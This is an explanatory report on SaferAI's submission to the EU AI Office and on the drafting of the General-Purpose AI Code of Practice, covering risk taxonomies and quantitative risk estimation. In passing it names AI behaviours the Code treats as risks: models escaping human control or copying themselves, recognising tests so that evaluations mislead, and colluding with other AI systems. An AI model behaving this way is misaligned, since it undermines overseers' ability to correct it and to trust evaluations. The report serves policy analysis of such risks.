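# SaferAI's 2024 submission to the EU AI Office on general-purpose AI, and the Code of Practice that followed

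## The 2024 consultation and SaferAI's part in it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary text that companies developing large AI models can use to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025 for the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models. Before they began, the AI Office held a public consultation on what the Code should contain. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on how AI developers should manage risk, submitted a response.

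### What the AI Act asks of model providers

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules on general-purpose AI models began to apply a year later. General-purpose models, such as large language models, can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. These rules apply to the provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market.

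Article 53 covers every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The European AI Office's *Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), the background paper to the consultation, summarizes the duties. A provider must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must also give information to the companies that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. Providers that release a model openly, including its weights, are largely exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

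Systemic risk is the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm in the EU that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 55 also requires providers of those models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and to assess and mitigate the risks they find. Providers must protect the models and the hardware they run on against attack, and must track and report serious incidents.

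The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, SaferAI's founder Siméon Campos (2025) put the threshold at roughly the scale of GPT-4 and said that chairs of the drafting groups had publicly suggested raising it to 10^26.

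Article 55 does not specify what counts as an adequate evaluation or how much risk is too much. Article 56 leaves those details to codes of practice, which neither the Council nor the Parliament had originally proposed. The idea seems to date from November 2023, when Italy, France and Germany objected to untested rules for foundation models and suggested codes of conduct instead. Negotiators then added codes of practice to the Act in the final talks, as a stopgap until a European standard exists.

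Signing the code is optional, but a provider that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other adequate means. If the drafting had failed, the Commission could have written common rules itself, which gave companies a reason to take part.

### The questionnaire

The consultation opened on 30 July 2024, alongside a call for people to join the drafting. The background paper set a deadline of 10 September. The AI Office later extended it to 18 September, the date shown on COMMUNIA's completed questionnaire, *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024).

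The form had three sections. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and another with how to review and monitor the Code once it existed. The section on systemic risk, where an organisation like SaferAI had most to say, had four parts:

- risk taxonomy, meaning a structured list of the kinds of risk that providers must consider;
- risk identification and assessment;
- technical risk mitigation;
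- internal risk management and governance.

Respondents could answer as much or as little as they liked and upload one additional document, for which the AI Office provided a template.

The four working groups largely followed the division of drafting that the AI Office had already decided on. Group 1 covered transparency and copyright, Group 2 the taxonomy and risk assessment, Group 3 technical mitigation, and Group 4 internal governance. According to the background paper, Group 2 was to develop its taxonomy from "a proposal by the AI Office", so the drafters' starting point on that subject did not come from the respondents.

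Six days after the deadline, the European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute* (2024) reported almost 430 submissions. The Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the exact figure as 427.

### From the submissions to the Code

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 30 July 2024 | Consultation opens |
| 18 September 2024 | Consultation closes |
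| 30 September 2024 | First plenary, with nearly 1,000 people attending |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, 36 pages |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, 66 pages |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, in four documents |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code, in three chapters |
| 1 August 2025 | Publication of the official assessments that the Code is adequate |

The Act had wanted the Code ready by 2 May 2025, so the final text came more than two months late.

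The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups for their expertise and independence, and did not pay them. Nine of the thirteen worked on systemic risk, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The chairs and vice-chairs drafted the Code, and no rule required them to reach consensus, so they could adopt measures that most participants disliked, and sometimes did.

How the 427 submissions were used is known only in general terms. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the first draft was based on the consultation and a workshop with model providers. For the third draft, the chairs also cited two further surveys, with 354 responses on the first draft and 336 on the second, as well as the research literature, international approaches, industry practice and the experience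 of providers and working-group members.

Providers had their own workshops with the chairs, more than ten by Campos's count. Other participants met the chairs mainly in four large plenaries, where few could speak, although a chair could grant a private meeting to anyone who asked.

Most of the rest went through written surveys. The European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) took respondents through the draft measure by measure, with options that included deleting a measure, and limited general comments to 2,000 characters. A notice on the same form, visible in the App Association's *Survey Response GPAI code of practice* (2024), told respondents to repeat any uploaded material in the free-text boxes so that the chairs would engage with it. That notice applied to the November survey, and it is unclear whether the documents respondents attached in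 the summer were read more closely.

### SaferAI

Campos co-founded EffiSciences, a French organisation that ran training courses in responsible AI, before founding SaferAI in 2023. He was SaferAI's executive director during the period of the Code, and the OECD's profile *Siméon Campos* now lists him as founder and board member. SaferAI's central idea is that AI developers should manage risk as the aviation, finance and nuclear power industries do, with explicit methods for estimating a danger and deciding whether it is acceptable. SaferAI set this out at length in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025).

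Much of SaferAI's work takes place in standards committees. James Gealy, its head of standardisation, spent fifteen years in the American and European space industries. According to the AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy* page, he co-leads the European standard on AI risk management, which is meant to support the AI Act, and edits an international specification on testing large language models. Membership in these bodies is organised by country. When the European committee met in Copenhagen in November 2025, SaferAI's representatives sat in their national delegations, according to the ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), while trade unions and consumer groups had their own representatives.

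SaferAI is better known for grading AI developers' risk management. It published its first ratings on 2 October 2024, two weeks after the consultation closed. Chow (2024) reported them for *Time* in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*. No company rated above "weak" in a second round in 2025. Anthropic scored highest (35%), followed by OpenAI (33%), Meta (22%), Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (18%). SaferAI also works for the industry it grades. It co-wrote the risk framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi.

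SaferAI's funding is mostly undisclosed. The fullest public account is on Manifund, a website where donors give grants to projects and explain their reasons. According to that page, SaferAI cannot publish a detailed list of its funders but has several institutional and private backers "from the wider AI safety space". One donor there, Adam Gleave, had about $125,000 left to give and put most of it into SaferAI. He called the group a reputable source on risk management and standards, but worried that fast growth under inexperienced leaders would strain it. He also noted that it was taking on many different projects at once.

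The same page lists "involvement in the EU AI Act Code of Practice" among SaferAI's activities but does not name the staff who took part or their working groups. Chloé Touzet, a former OECD researcher, led SaferAI's policy work and its contacts with policymakers. Her role makes her a likely participant, but it is weak evidence that she took part.

### The filing

SaferAI had to submit its answer to the consultation in English, through the online form, by 18:00 on 18 September 2024. Neither SaferAI nor the Commission appears to have published the answer, so its length and main requests are unknown, as is whether SaferAI used the option to attach a document. SaferAI's other publications and talks show what it wanted from the Code, but they don't record what it told the AI Office. SaferAI's risk management framework, for instance, came out in February 2025, five months after the deadline and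 after two drafts of the Code.

Other respondents published their answers themselves. COMMUNIA, which campaigns on copyright, posted its completed form. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, published an ordinary policy paper, *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation ‘Future-Proof AI Act’* (2024). The AI Office warned in its background paper that contributions "may be made publicly available", but it committed only to publishing a summary based on aggregated data, without quoting respondents directly. Readers could not have used such a summary to trace a passage in the Code to a particular respondent.

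On 8 January 2025, Robert Gorwa, a researcher at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, asked the Commission for the originals of every document submitted, under the EU's access-to-documents regulation. The Commission extended its deadline to 19 February and then missed it. Their correspondence is on a public website for such requests, under the heading *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*.

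The Commission seems to have objected in its eventual reply to the work involved, because Gorwa then offered to settle for the 22 submissions from providers of general-purpose models. He argued that every respondent had accepted that contributions might become public, so the Commission did not need to consult them again or redact anything. After two reminders, the Commission sent one message with five attachments and later another with fourteen. The correspondence does not show what the attachments contained, and the website still lists it as unknown whether the last reply included the information.

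The outcome does not affect SaferAI's submission. SaferAI does not provide a general-purpose model, so Gorwa's narrowed request excluded its submission, along with some four hundred others. A new request for SaferAI's submission alone would be much less work for the Commission than the request it resisted in 2025.

### Telling influence from agreement

SaferAI and the Code agree on a good deal, as would be expected from their shared sources. Both borrow from the risk management of older industries. Campos noted that sectors as different as chemicals and aviation have arrived at the same basic steps, and that the Code builds on them. Both could also draw on what AI companies were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which Campos co-authored, compared the third draft's safety and security measures with companies'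 existing commitments and practices. Where a measure already had a precedent in a company's policy, the drafters did not need SaferAI to suggest it.

Evidence of influence would have to be more specific, ideally distinctive wording or an unusual requirement that appears in SaferAI's submission, then in the Code, and nowhere else. Checking for this requires reading the submission and a fair number of the other 426, since several groups may have asked for the same thing in similar terms.

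The chairs signed a confidentiality declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees in writing, so their silence on SaferAI does not show whether the filing mattered to them. Campos's remark that the Code has "largely improved upon" SaferAI's framework does not settle the question either. It concerns the framework rather than the filing, and Campos does not say there that the drafters used the framework to write the Code.

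The remaining evidence is in the public drafts. A change between drafts that no other source explains would be some evidence of influence, but this test is weaker for SaferAI's filing because the consultation closed eight weeks before the first draft appeared. Any effect of the filing would most likely show up in the differences between the AI Office's initial proposals and that first draft. Later changes have more immediate causes in the surveys and the provider workshops. Unchanged text is also hard to interpret, because the chairs cautioned in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they might not have got to it yet.

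SaferAI also had other ways to reach the drafters. Working group participants could comment on the wording of each draft, which gave them a better chance of changing the text than answering a questionnaire before any draft existed. So even a passage that clearly came from SaferAI might have come from a working group comment in early 2025 rather than from its September 2024 submission.

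## Which risks the Code should cover

In 2024, the AI Office asked respondents two questions about the risk taxonomy: whether the Office's list of systemic risks was comprehensive (Question 10) and where such risks come from (Question 11). Respondents could tick boxes and add up to 700 characters of comment on each question.

The list combined recital 110 of the AI Act with international work on AI risk. It appears in full on the form completed by Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group. Four of the seven named risks came under "model malfunctions":

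- harmful bias and discrimination;
- misinformation and harm to privacy;
- major accidents, meaning events that could set off a chain reaction across a city or a whole sector;
- loss of control, including models that copy themselves or train other models.

The other three came under malicious use: disinformation, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. A catch-all category covered anything else with foreseeable effects on public health, safety, democratic processes, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

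This was probably the AI Office proposal that Group 2 was due to start from, or something close to it. The form did not rank the risks. Respondents who ticked "comprehensive" could not have known that the drafters would make some risks compulsory and leave others largely to each company's judgement.

### SaferAI's case for a common list

SaferAI made its clearest comments on the list of risks in July and August 2025, when the text was already final. It explained why it valued a common list, but did not say which risks it would have added or split.

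In his August talk, Campos complained that AI companies had been "cherry picking" which risks to cover. Some companies' safety policies covered persuasion and others didn't, and the same was true of cyberattacks. He knew of no company that covered all the usual risks, except perhaps Google DeepMind. He thought the Code's biggest change to how companies identify risks would be a baseline set of risks that every company has to cover.

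Henry Papadatos, also of SaferAI, had given examples a month earlier in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He wrote that Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation and covered cyber offence incompletely, and that Meta's left out loss of control.

A company may have good reasons for leaving a risk out of its policy, such as believing that its models are too weak to cause the harm. The Code still allows a signatory to reach that conclusion, but the signatory must now analyse the risk first instead of simply omitting it.

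The baseline, however, applies only to signatories. Meta, one of Papadatos's two examples, had not signed when Campos spoke. Article 55 still obliges Meta to assess systemic risks, but Meta can argue for its own account of what they are. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office had already pointed out that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for every provider, signatory or not. It suggested that the list might therefore belong in official guidelines, but the list stayed in the Code.

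Campos also distinguished between categories of risk, such as biological weapons, and factors that change how dangerous a model is across several categories. His example was in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from the text it is given. Early language models lacked this ability, and nobody predicted it. Once it appeared, developers needed to reassess what could go wrong. A list of harms would miss in-context learning because it is not itself a harm, so Campos wanted companies to search for new factors as well as test for the risks they already had in mind.

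### From seven risks to four

In the table, "required" means every signatory had to treat the risk as systemic, and "secondary" means the text only suggested considering it when looking for further risks.

| Risk | Questionnaire | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN | Listed | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Required | Required | Required | Required |
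| Loss of control | Listed | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required | Required |
| Automated AI research | Part of loss of control | Required | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Listed, as disinformation | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Discrimination | Listed | Required | Required | Secondary | Secondary |
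| Misinformation | Listed, with privacy | Part of manipulation | Not named | Secondary, as "false content" | Secondary, as "false content" |
| Privacy | Listed | Secondary | Secondary | Secondary | Secondary |
| Major accidents | Listed | Secondary | Secondary | Secondary | Secondary |
| Sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Not named | Open question | Secondary | Secondary | Secondary |
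| Concentration of power | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Secondary |

In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs moved privacy and major accidents to the second tier. They also gave automated AI research its own entry, reasoning that it could speed up AI development and lead to unpredictable new models. Both changes shifted the list from familiar harms towards the dangers of very capable models. The chairs had not settled on a test for what belonged on the list and asked participants to suggest one.

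The Code's second draft proposed its own tests for which risks to include. A risk should be recognised in major international frameworks, a model provider should be able to assess it, and existing work should show that at least part of it can be measured. The draft no longer listed automated AI research separately, and it narrowed the manipulation entry to concentrate on organised campaigns and election interference. In the first draft, that entry had extended to misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge".

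The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) made the largest cut, removing discrimination from the required list and leaving four risks. The chairs said they had focused the list on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They also restored the name "loss of control", which participants had found clearer than "loss of human oversight".

The four survived into the final text, which Alexander Zacherl, one of the vice-chairs, reproduces on his unofficial website *Code of Practice* (2025). In outline, they are:

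- **CBRN:** helping people to carry out attacks with such weapons, or contributing to accidents, for instance by making the weapons much easier to obtain;
- **loss of control:** humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- **cyber offence:** enabling sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure;
- **harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

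The chairs rewrote the manipulation entry again at this stage. The third draft had defined manipulation by whether a person makes a harmful decision they would not otherwise have made, and gave large-scale fraud as an example. The final definition omits fraud and instead mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, a small gain for the groups that wanted democracy at the centre of the Code.

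### Capabilities, propensities and other sources

Question 11 listed eight possible sources of risk, including a model's autonomy, its access to tools, how a company releases it, and the amount of computing power and data used to train it. In the first draft, the chairs reorganised these into capabilities, propensities (what a model tends to do), and affordances and context (what its surroundings make possible). They dropped training compute and data from the list.

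The first draft had headings for "dangerous" capabilities and propensities. The chairs removed the adjective in the second draft and explained that capabilities are not risks in themselves, since many also make a model useful. They applied the same logic to automated AI research, which they reclassified from a risk in its own right to a capability that might contribute to loss of control.

The final version of the Code lists fourteen capabilities, ten propensities and thirteen other sources of risk. They include the ability to recognise when someone is testing the model, the tendency to collude with other AI systems, and the number of people using the model. Signatories use these lists when deciding whether a risk beyond the required four is systemic. Campos said he had never seen such good taxonomies of dangerous capabilities and propensities.

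### Speculative risks

Some respondents thought the list gave too much attention to dangers that might never occur. The Center for Data Innovation asked the AI Office to separate actual risks from speculative ones and to draw on the international AI community when identifying risks, according to Ayesha Bhatti's summary in *Comments to the European AI Office on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI Models*.

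SaferAI got more of what it wanted on international recognition than on speculation. The chairs used international recognition as one of their tests in the second draft, and the final text also cites international approaches as a basis for the four risks. On speculation, the early drafts were closer to SaferAI's request than the final text was. Under the first draft, signatories were to consider whether a risk had a precedent and how its probability compared with its severity. The chairs dropped both points in the second draft, and in the third they removed the test of whether existing work had shown that a risk could be assessed.

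The Code's drafters answer this kind of criticism with the precautionary principle, which they included from the second draft onwards. When the science doesn't yet permit a full assessment, signatories are to consider where research and adoption are heading. This is a reasonable ground for listing loss of control, since a provider that waited for a precedent would act only after the harm had occurred. It doesn't explain why loss of control should rank above discrimination, for which precedents exist.

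Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released AI models, had different objections. In *EU AI Act*, its December 2024 comments on the first draft, its staff argued that general-purpose AI was likely to cause systemic harm mainly unintentionally, through companies rolling out immature products on an enormous scale, and that the taxonomy almost entirely missed this. They also thought there was too little scientific consensus behind the chosen risks. Small developers depend on shared, open methods for reducing risk, which are harder to build without agreement on the problem.

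The chairs addressed the concern about small developers fairly well by writing the safety chapter on the assumption that only about five to fifteen companies would have to follow it. They did less about hasty deployment. The final Code includes poor reliability, a large user base and unsuitable uses as sources of risk, but the resulting harm is not itself one of the four listed risks. Because a badly designed product can do damage even with a mediocre model, a provider could argue that the harm isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities and so isn't systemic. The third draft focused more sharply on those capabilities, which moved the Code further from what Hugging Face wanted.

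### Fundamental rights

The longest dispute concerned fundamental rights. Liberties, a European civil liberties network, told the AI Office in September 2024 that the Code should protect these rights and address bias and fairness. Homo Digitalis wanted the list of risks to cover the full range of rights, not mainly privacy and non-discrimination. After the first draft, ALLAI (2024), a Dutch group that promotes responsible AI, asked the chairs to add broad effects on fundamental rights to the systemic risks.

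Homo Digitalis also asked the AI Office to refer to the risk of infringing a right rather than the risk of harm, because under EU case law a person can establish a violation without proving harm. If the Code required proof of harm, providers could argue that their design choices had not caused it, and the people affected would rarely have the documents or expertise to show otherwise. But the AI Act itself defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and the Code's drafters could not change that. The final Code does, however, include capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" among its sources of risk.

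These groups lost most in the third draft. The chairs called the omitted risks serious but judged that other laws dealt with them better. They pointed to the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation and the EU's laws on digital services and markets. On this view, for example, the company that builds or uses a recruitment tool is mainly responsible for discrimination by the tool.

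Civil society organisations replied in a joint letter, which the digital rights group CDT (2025) published in March. They argued that the Act requires providers to assess every systemic risk, whatever duties other companies have, and that a shorter list could mislead providers about their obligations. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a member of three of the working groups, said the draft had moved further from the spirit of the Act.

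Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act also complained that month, in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. They objected to narrowing an agreed law through a code of practice, and warned of the consequences if providers of the most influential models adopted extreme political positions or made foreign interference in elections easier.

The civil society groups were right that Article 55 makes no exception for risks that other laws also cover. The chairs had a stronger argument in the Act's definition, under which a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Much discrimination doesn't meet that definition, because older and weaker models discriminate too. The chairs' critics have less reason to complain about political manipulation, which remained among the four risks, though the lawmakers' worry about a provider's own political slant fits that entry less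 well.

The final Code moved partway back towards the critics' position. Under the third draft, signatories had to add a second-tier risk only if they could reasonably foresee their model posing it. Now they must draw on the second-tier examples when listing possible systemic risks, and then analyse the risks on that list. The examples include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes, as well as two new ones, public mental health and concentration of power.

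A signatory can still exclude discrimination at the end of this process if it concludes that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities. When the final text was published, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter urged the Commission to make that limit explicit in its enforcement priorities.

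## How risk should be estimated and judged

Once a company has listed the risks its model might pose, it has to estimate each one and decide whether it is acceptable. Under SaferAI's *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a company states in advance how much risk it will tolerate, preferably as a number, and works back from that limit to the test scores and safeguards that would keep risk within it. The Code has many of the same steps, but a signatory can complete them without quantifying any risk.

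### SaferAI's method

A developer begins with the risks that researchers have already described. It may leave out a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. The developer then looks for new risks through open-ended red teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company probe the model without keeping to a fixed list of dangers. They might find that a model can now take in texts long enough to teach it dangerous biology that it did not learn in training.

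For the most serious risks, the developer builds a risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how the AI model could lead to a given harm, and includes probabilities where it can estimate them. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation build theirs from event trees, which trace the consequences of a fault, and fault trees, which trace an accident back to its possible causes. In a risk model for cybercrime, one step might be a criminal group using a language model to find weaknesses in software.

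The developer also sets a risk tolerance, the highest level of risk it may accept. SaferAI would ideally express this as probability times severity, but where severity is hard to quantify, it accepts a described scenario with a numerical probability. Its example is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In aviation, the US regulator sets the limit at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. SaferAI thinks regulators should also set the limits for AI, through a democratic process, and that developers should set and document their own until then.

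Nobody can measure a yearly probability of catastrophe directly, so the developer translates the tolerance into things it can measure. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how dangerous a model is, such as its score on a capability test. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work. The thresholds for the two are paired, so if the model reaches a certain score, the safeguards must reach a certain level. The tolerance and the score together determine that level. SaferAI notes that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so in practice developers mostly control risk by limiting how capable their models become.

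The link between a test score and a real-world probability has to come largely from expert judgement. SaferAI suggests the Delphi method, a structured way of questioning a panel of experts. The panel might decide which cybersecurity tasks a model would have to master before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company rose by ten percentage points. Those tasks would then make up the test, so a model's score could be tied to an estimated increase in risk.

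If the safeguards cannot reach the required level, the developer must halt development until they can. SaferAI wants most of the preparation done before the final training run, while there is still time to build strong safeguards and before release deadlines put pressure on the people making the decision.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tolerance for a certain catastrophe is a 1 in 1,000 chance a year, and that experts expect people to try to cause it 20 times a year. When the probabilities are this small, the yearly risk is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. To stay within the tolerance, the chance that each attempt succeeds can be at most 0.001 ÷ 20 = 0.00005, or 0.005%.

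The experts also judge that a model scoring 70% on a particular test would raise an attacker's chance of success to 0.05%. The yearly risk would then be 20 × 0.05% = 1%, ten times the tolerance. To bring it back to 0.1%, the safeguards must stop nine attempts in ten, which leaves two a year.

The test score is the key risk indicator, with a threshold of 70%. The share of attempts that the safeguards stop is the key control indicator, with a threshold of 90%. The success probabilities and the number of attempts belong to the risk model, which connects the score to the safeguards.

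Both of those inputs are guesses, and either could easily be wrong by a factor of ten:

| Attempts a year | Chance of success with the model | Yearly risk without safeguards | Share the safeguards must stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.05% | 1% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.5% | about 10% | 99% |
| 200 | 0.05% | about 10% | 99% |
| 200 | 0.5% | about 63% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.005% | 0.1% | none |
| 2 | 0.05% | 0.1% | none |

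A company that relied on the original guesses and stopped 90% of attempts would run a yearly risk of about 1% if either guess were ten times too low. If either were ten times too high, it would have built safeguards it didn't need.

The calculation also assumes that attackers fail whenever the safeguards stop them. If they carried on without the model and succeeded 0.001% of the time, the safeguards would have to stop about 92% of attempts instead of 90%.

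### From the first draft to the final Code

The first draft of the Code had signatories trace the "pathways" from a model to a harm and estimate "the probability of such risks materialising through those pathways". The European Commission's second draft split tracing the pathways and estimating the risk into separate measures. The final text, as Zacherl reproduces it, adds a requirement that signatories write scenarios for each risk before modelling it.

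Campos thought the scenarios were very important. Companies other than Meta had almost never published the scenarios behind their safety policies, so critics had trouble disputing thresholds whose basis they couldn't see.

Model evaluations supply much of the evidence. The first draft of the Code required them to be "best-in-class", which the chairs changed to "state-of-the-art" in the second draft. They defined the new term as methods that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators, and excluded saturated benchmarks, on which models already score close to the maximum. Evaluations also needed internal validity (the result is correct for the test itself) and external validity (the result predicts how the model behaves outside the test). SaferAI's method depends heavily on external validity because it uses test scores as a proxy for real-world danger. Campos warned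 that models able to recognise a test could "drastically undermine the value of evaluations".

The second draft included possible numerical targets for this work. For example, 75% of the evaluations a company relied on would have had to show high validity, and other researchers would have had to reproduce half of those used for the highest level of risk. According to the European Commission, the chairs removed all such targets in the third draft and relied on stronger reporting duties instead. The final Code still requires state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing of the kind SaferAI recommends. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that risk modelling should shape the evaluations and that monitoring after release should inform the analysis.

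The second draft of the Code called for an estimate of "the level of risk", using techniques that "can be quantitative as well as qualitative". The final text calls for an estimate of both the probability and the severity of harm, and the estimate "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". Its examples include a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros, and a single word such as "moderate" or "critical".

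Campos welcomed this duty and said it allowed semi-quantitative estimates, by which he meant orders of magnitude or intervals instead of single figures. But the Code also accepts purely verbal estimates, as long as the signatory's method is state of the art.

SaferAI and the Code differ most over how to define the limit on risk. The Code's first draft had "tiers of severity", including one at which the risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". The chairs asked participants whether "severity" was the right word, given that risk also depends on probability. In the second draft they switched to "risk tiers", which a company could define by capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or a mixture of these. A tier based on expected harm would have come close to SaferAI's risk tolerance. For the four required risks, however, the final Code makes companies define tiers by what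 a model can do and lets them add risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached.

In SaferAI's terms, a capability tier is a threshold for a key risk indicator. A signatory must justify why its tiers keep risk acceptable, but it need not quantify the risk it will tolerate. The second draft called for tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale" across companies where possible, following any guidance from the AI Office on what was unacceptable. The final measure on tiers omits this, so two signatories could accept quite different levels of risk from similar models.

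The Code contains even less that corresponds to SaferAI's key control indicators. Signatories describe in general terms which safeguards they would need at each tier, and their safety measures must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". They do not have to commit to a figure like the 90% in the example.

The final Code is stricter than the early drafts about when a company may proceed with a model. The first draft allowed a company to continue with a model that met the company's own conditions for stopping, after "the presentation of a cost-benefit analysis". The second draft encouraged signatories to consider a model's benefits when justifying its release. Under the final Code, a signatory may keep developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. That decision must include a safety margin for flawed tests, later improvements in the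 model and safeguards that fail. If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment.

SaferAI's framework has a similar rule. It allows cost-benefit analysis only earlier, when a company justifies a risk tolerance that departs from the norms of other industries. Campos expected the Code to prevent companies from adding makeshift safeguards when they ought to stop. Whether it does will depend on how closely the AI Office examines companies' reasoning, because each signatory judges for itself whether its risks are acceptable.

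### Whether the estimates are good enough

The main objection to SaferAI's method is that its probabilities are too uncertain to regulate by. Nobody has a record of AI-assisted catastrophes from which to calculate how often attempts succeed. In the example, a tenfold error in one guess could mean the difference between needing no safeguards and needing to stop 90% of attempts. A company could also choose guesses that let it release its model on schedule.

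SaferAI concedes much of this. It gives a fictional example that links a score of 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to a required level of protection against theft and a yearly limit on the risk of economic damage. But it says such links are hard to establish with current methods, and it concludes that these methods are insufficient to show rigorously that safeguards keep risk below the tolerance.

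*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, raised a related concern about whether companies were ready for the Code. It called some provisions "inconsistent with ecosystem readiness" and warned that they would use up limited risk management resources without clear benefit. The complaint was general, but risk estimation is plausibly one duty that came before the methods for carrying it out.

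Campos answers that even a rough estimate is useful. A company might put the odds of someone using its model to kill more than a thousand people at between 1 and 10%. Whether that range is enough for a decision depends on the risk tolerance. If the tolerance were 0.1%, even the lowest estimate would be far too high, so a more precise one would not change the decision. If it were 5%, the risk could be above or below the tolerance, and the company would need better evidence or would have to act as if the risk were 10%. The Code's safety margin could account for this uncertainty, but the text does not specify its size. In the worked example, a tenfold margin would raise the required share of stopped attempts from 90% to 99%.

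SaferAI argues more convincingly that companies already accept some level of risk, whether or not they state it. A company that releases a model has judged its safeguards good enough, which implies that it tolerates the remaining risk. Calling that risk "moderate" requires the same guesses about attackers as giving a number, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the word means 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. This is a good reason to make companies disclose their estimates to the AI Office, but a weaker reason to make a particular number a legal limit, since a regulator who fined a company for exceeding 1 in 1,000 would have to defend the estimate in court.

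The Code already accepts uncertain figures elsewhere. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached, and they may give a range of dates or a probability distribution.

Building a risk model can be useful even when the final number is poor. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of an attack with one especially difficult step, at which people without AI nearly always fail. Evaluators who found this step while building the model would know which ability to test first. The paper defends expert judgement by noting that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. The comparison is imperfect, because nuclear engineers can also check their experts' estimates against decades of operating records.

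SaferAI's most developed attempt at quantification concerns cyberattacks. Campos announced the work in August 2025, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) came out that December, along with a paper on the general approach, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The cyber study proceeds in four steps:

1. The researchers choose attack scenarios and estimate the risk without AI, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.
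2. They take scores on Cybench and BountyBench, another set of cybersecurity tasks, as key risk indicators.
3. Human experts and language models estimate how each part of the risk changes with those scores.
4. A Bayesian network, a map of linked quantities in which each one's probability depends on those leading to it, combines the estimates. Repeated sampling from the network produces a spread of results.

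This design makes uncertainty more visible than a single figure would, since the researchers can see which inputs contribute most to it. Comparing the language models' estimates with the experts' is a useful check on consistency, but it can't show that either set of estimates is right.

The study's main result is the proportionate increase in expected harm that AI causes. Such a ratio can be informative even if the estimate of harm without AI is somewhat off. But a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 a year is an absolute limit, so a company applying it would need to get that estimate right as well. Cybercrime is also a favourable case because attacks happen constantly and leave data, while there is no comparable record for loss of control.

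Even for cyberattacks, the data can go out of date quickly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a shift, in less than a year, from AI that assisted individual attackers to autonomous agents that carry out multi-stage attacks. Such a shift could make an estimate of yearly attempts obsolete before a company finishes its assessment. The paper nevertheless concludes that thresholds should be quantitative, so people can tell when a model is approaching one. It also recommends Bayesian networks, but acknowledges that they have important limitations.

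Companies have had little incentive to improve these methods in public. Campos said that some probably estimate risk internally but don't publish the results, for fear of bad publicity. He doubted that the figures would appear in the public summaries the Code requires. Without them, outside researchers couldn't compare a company's estimates with later events.

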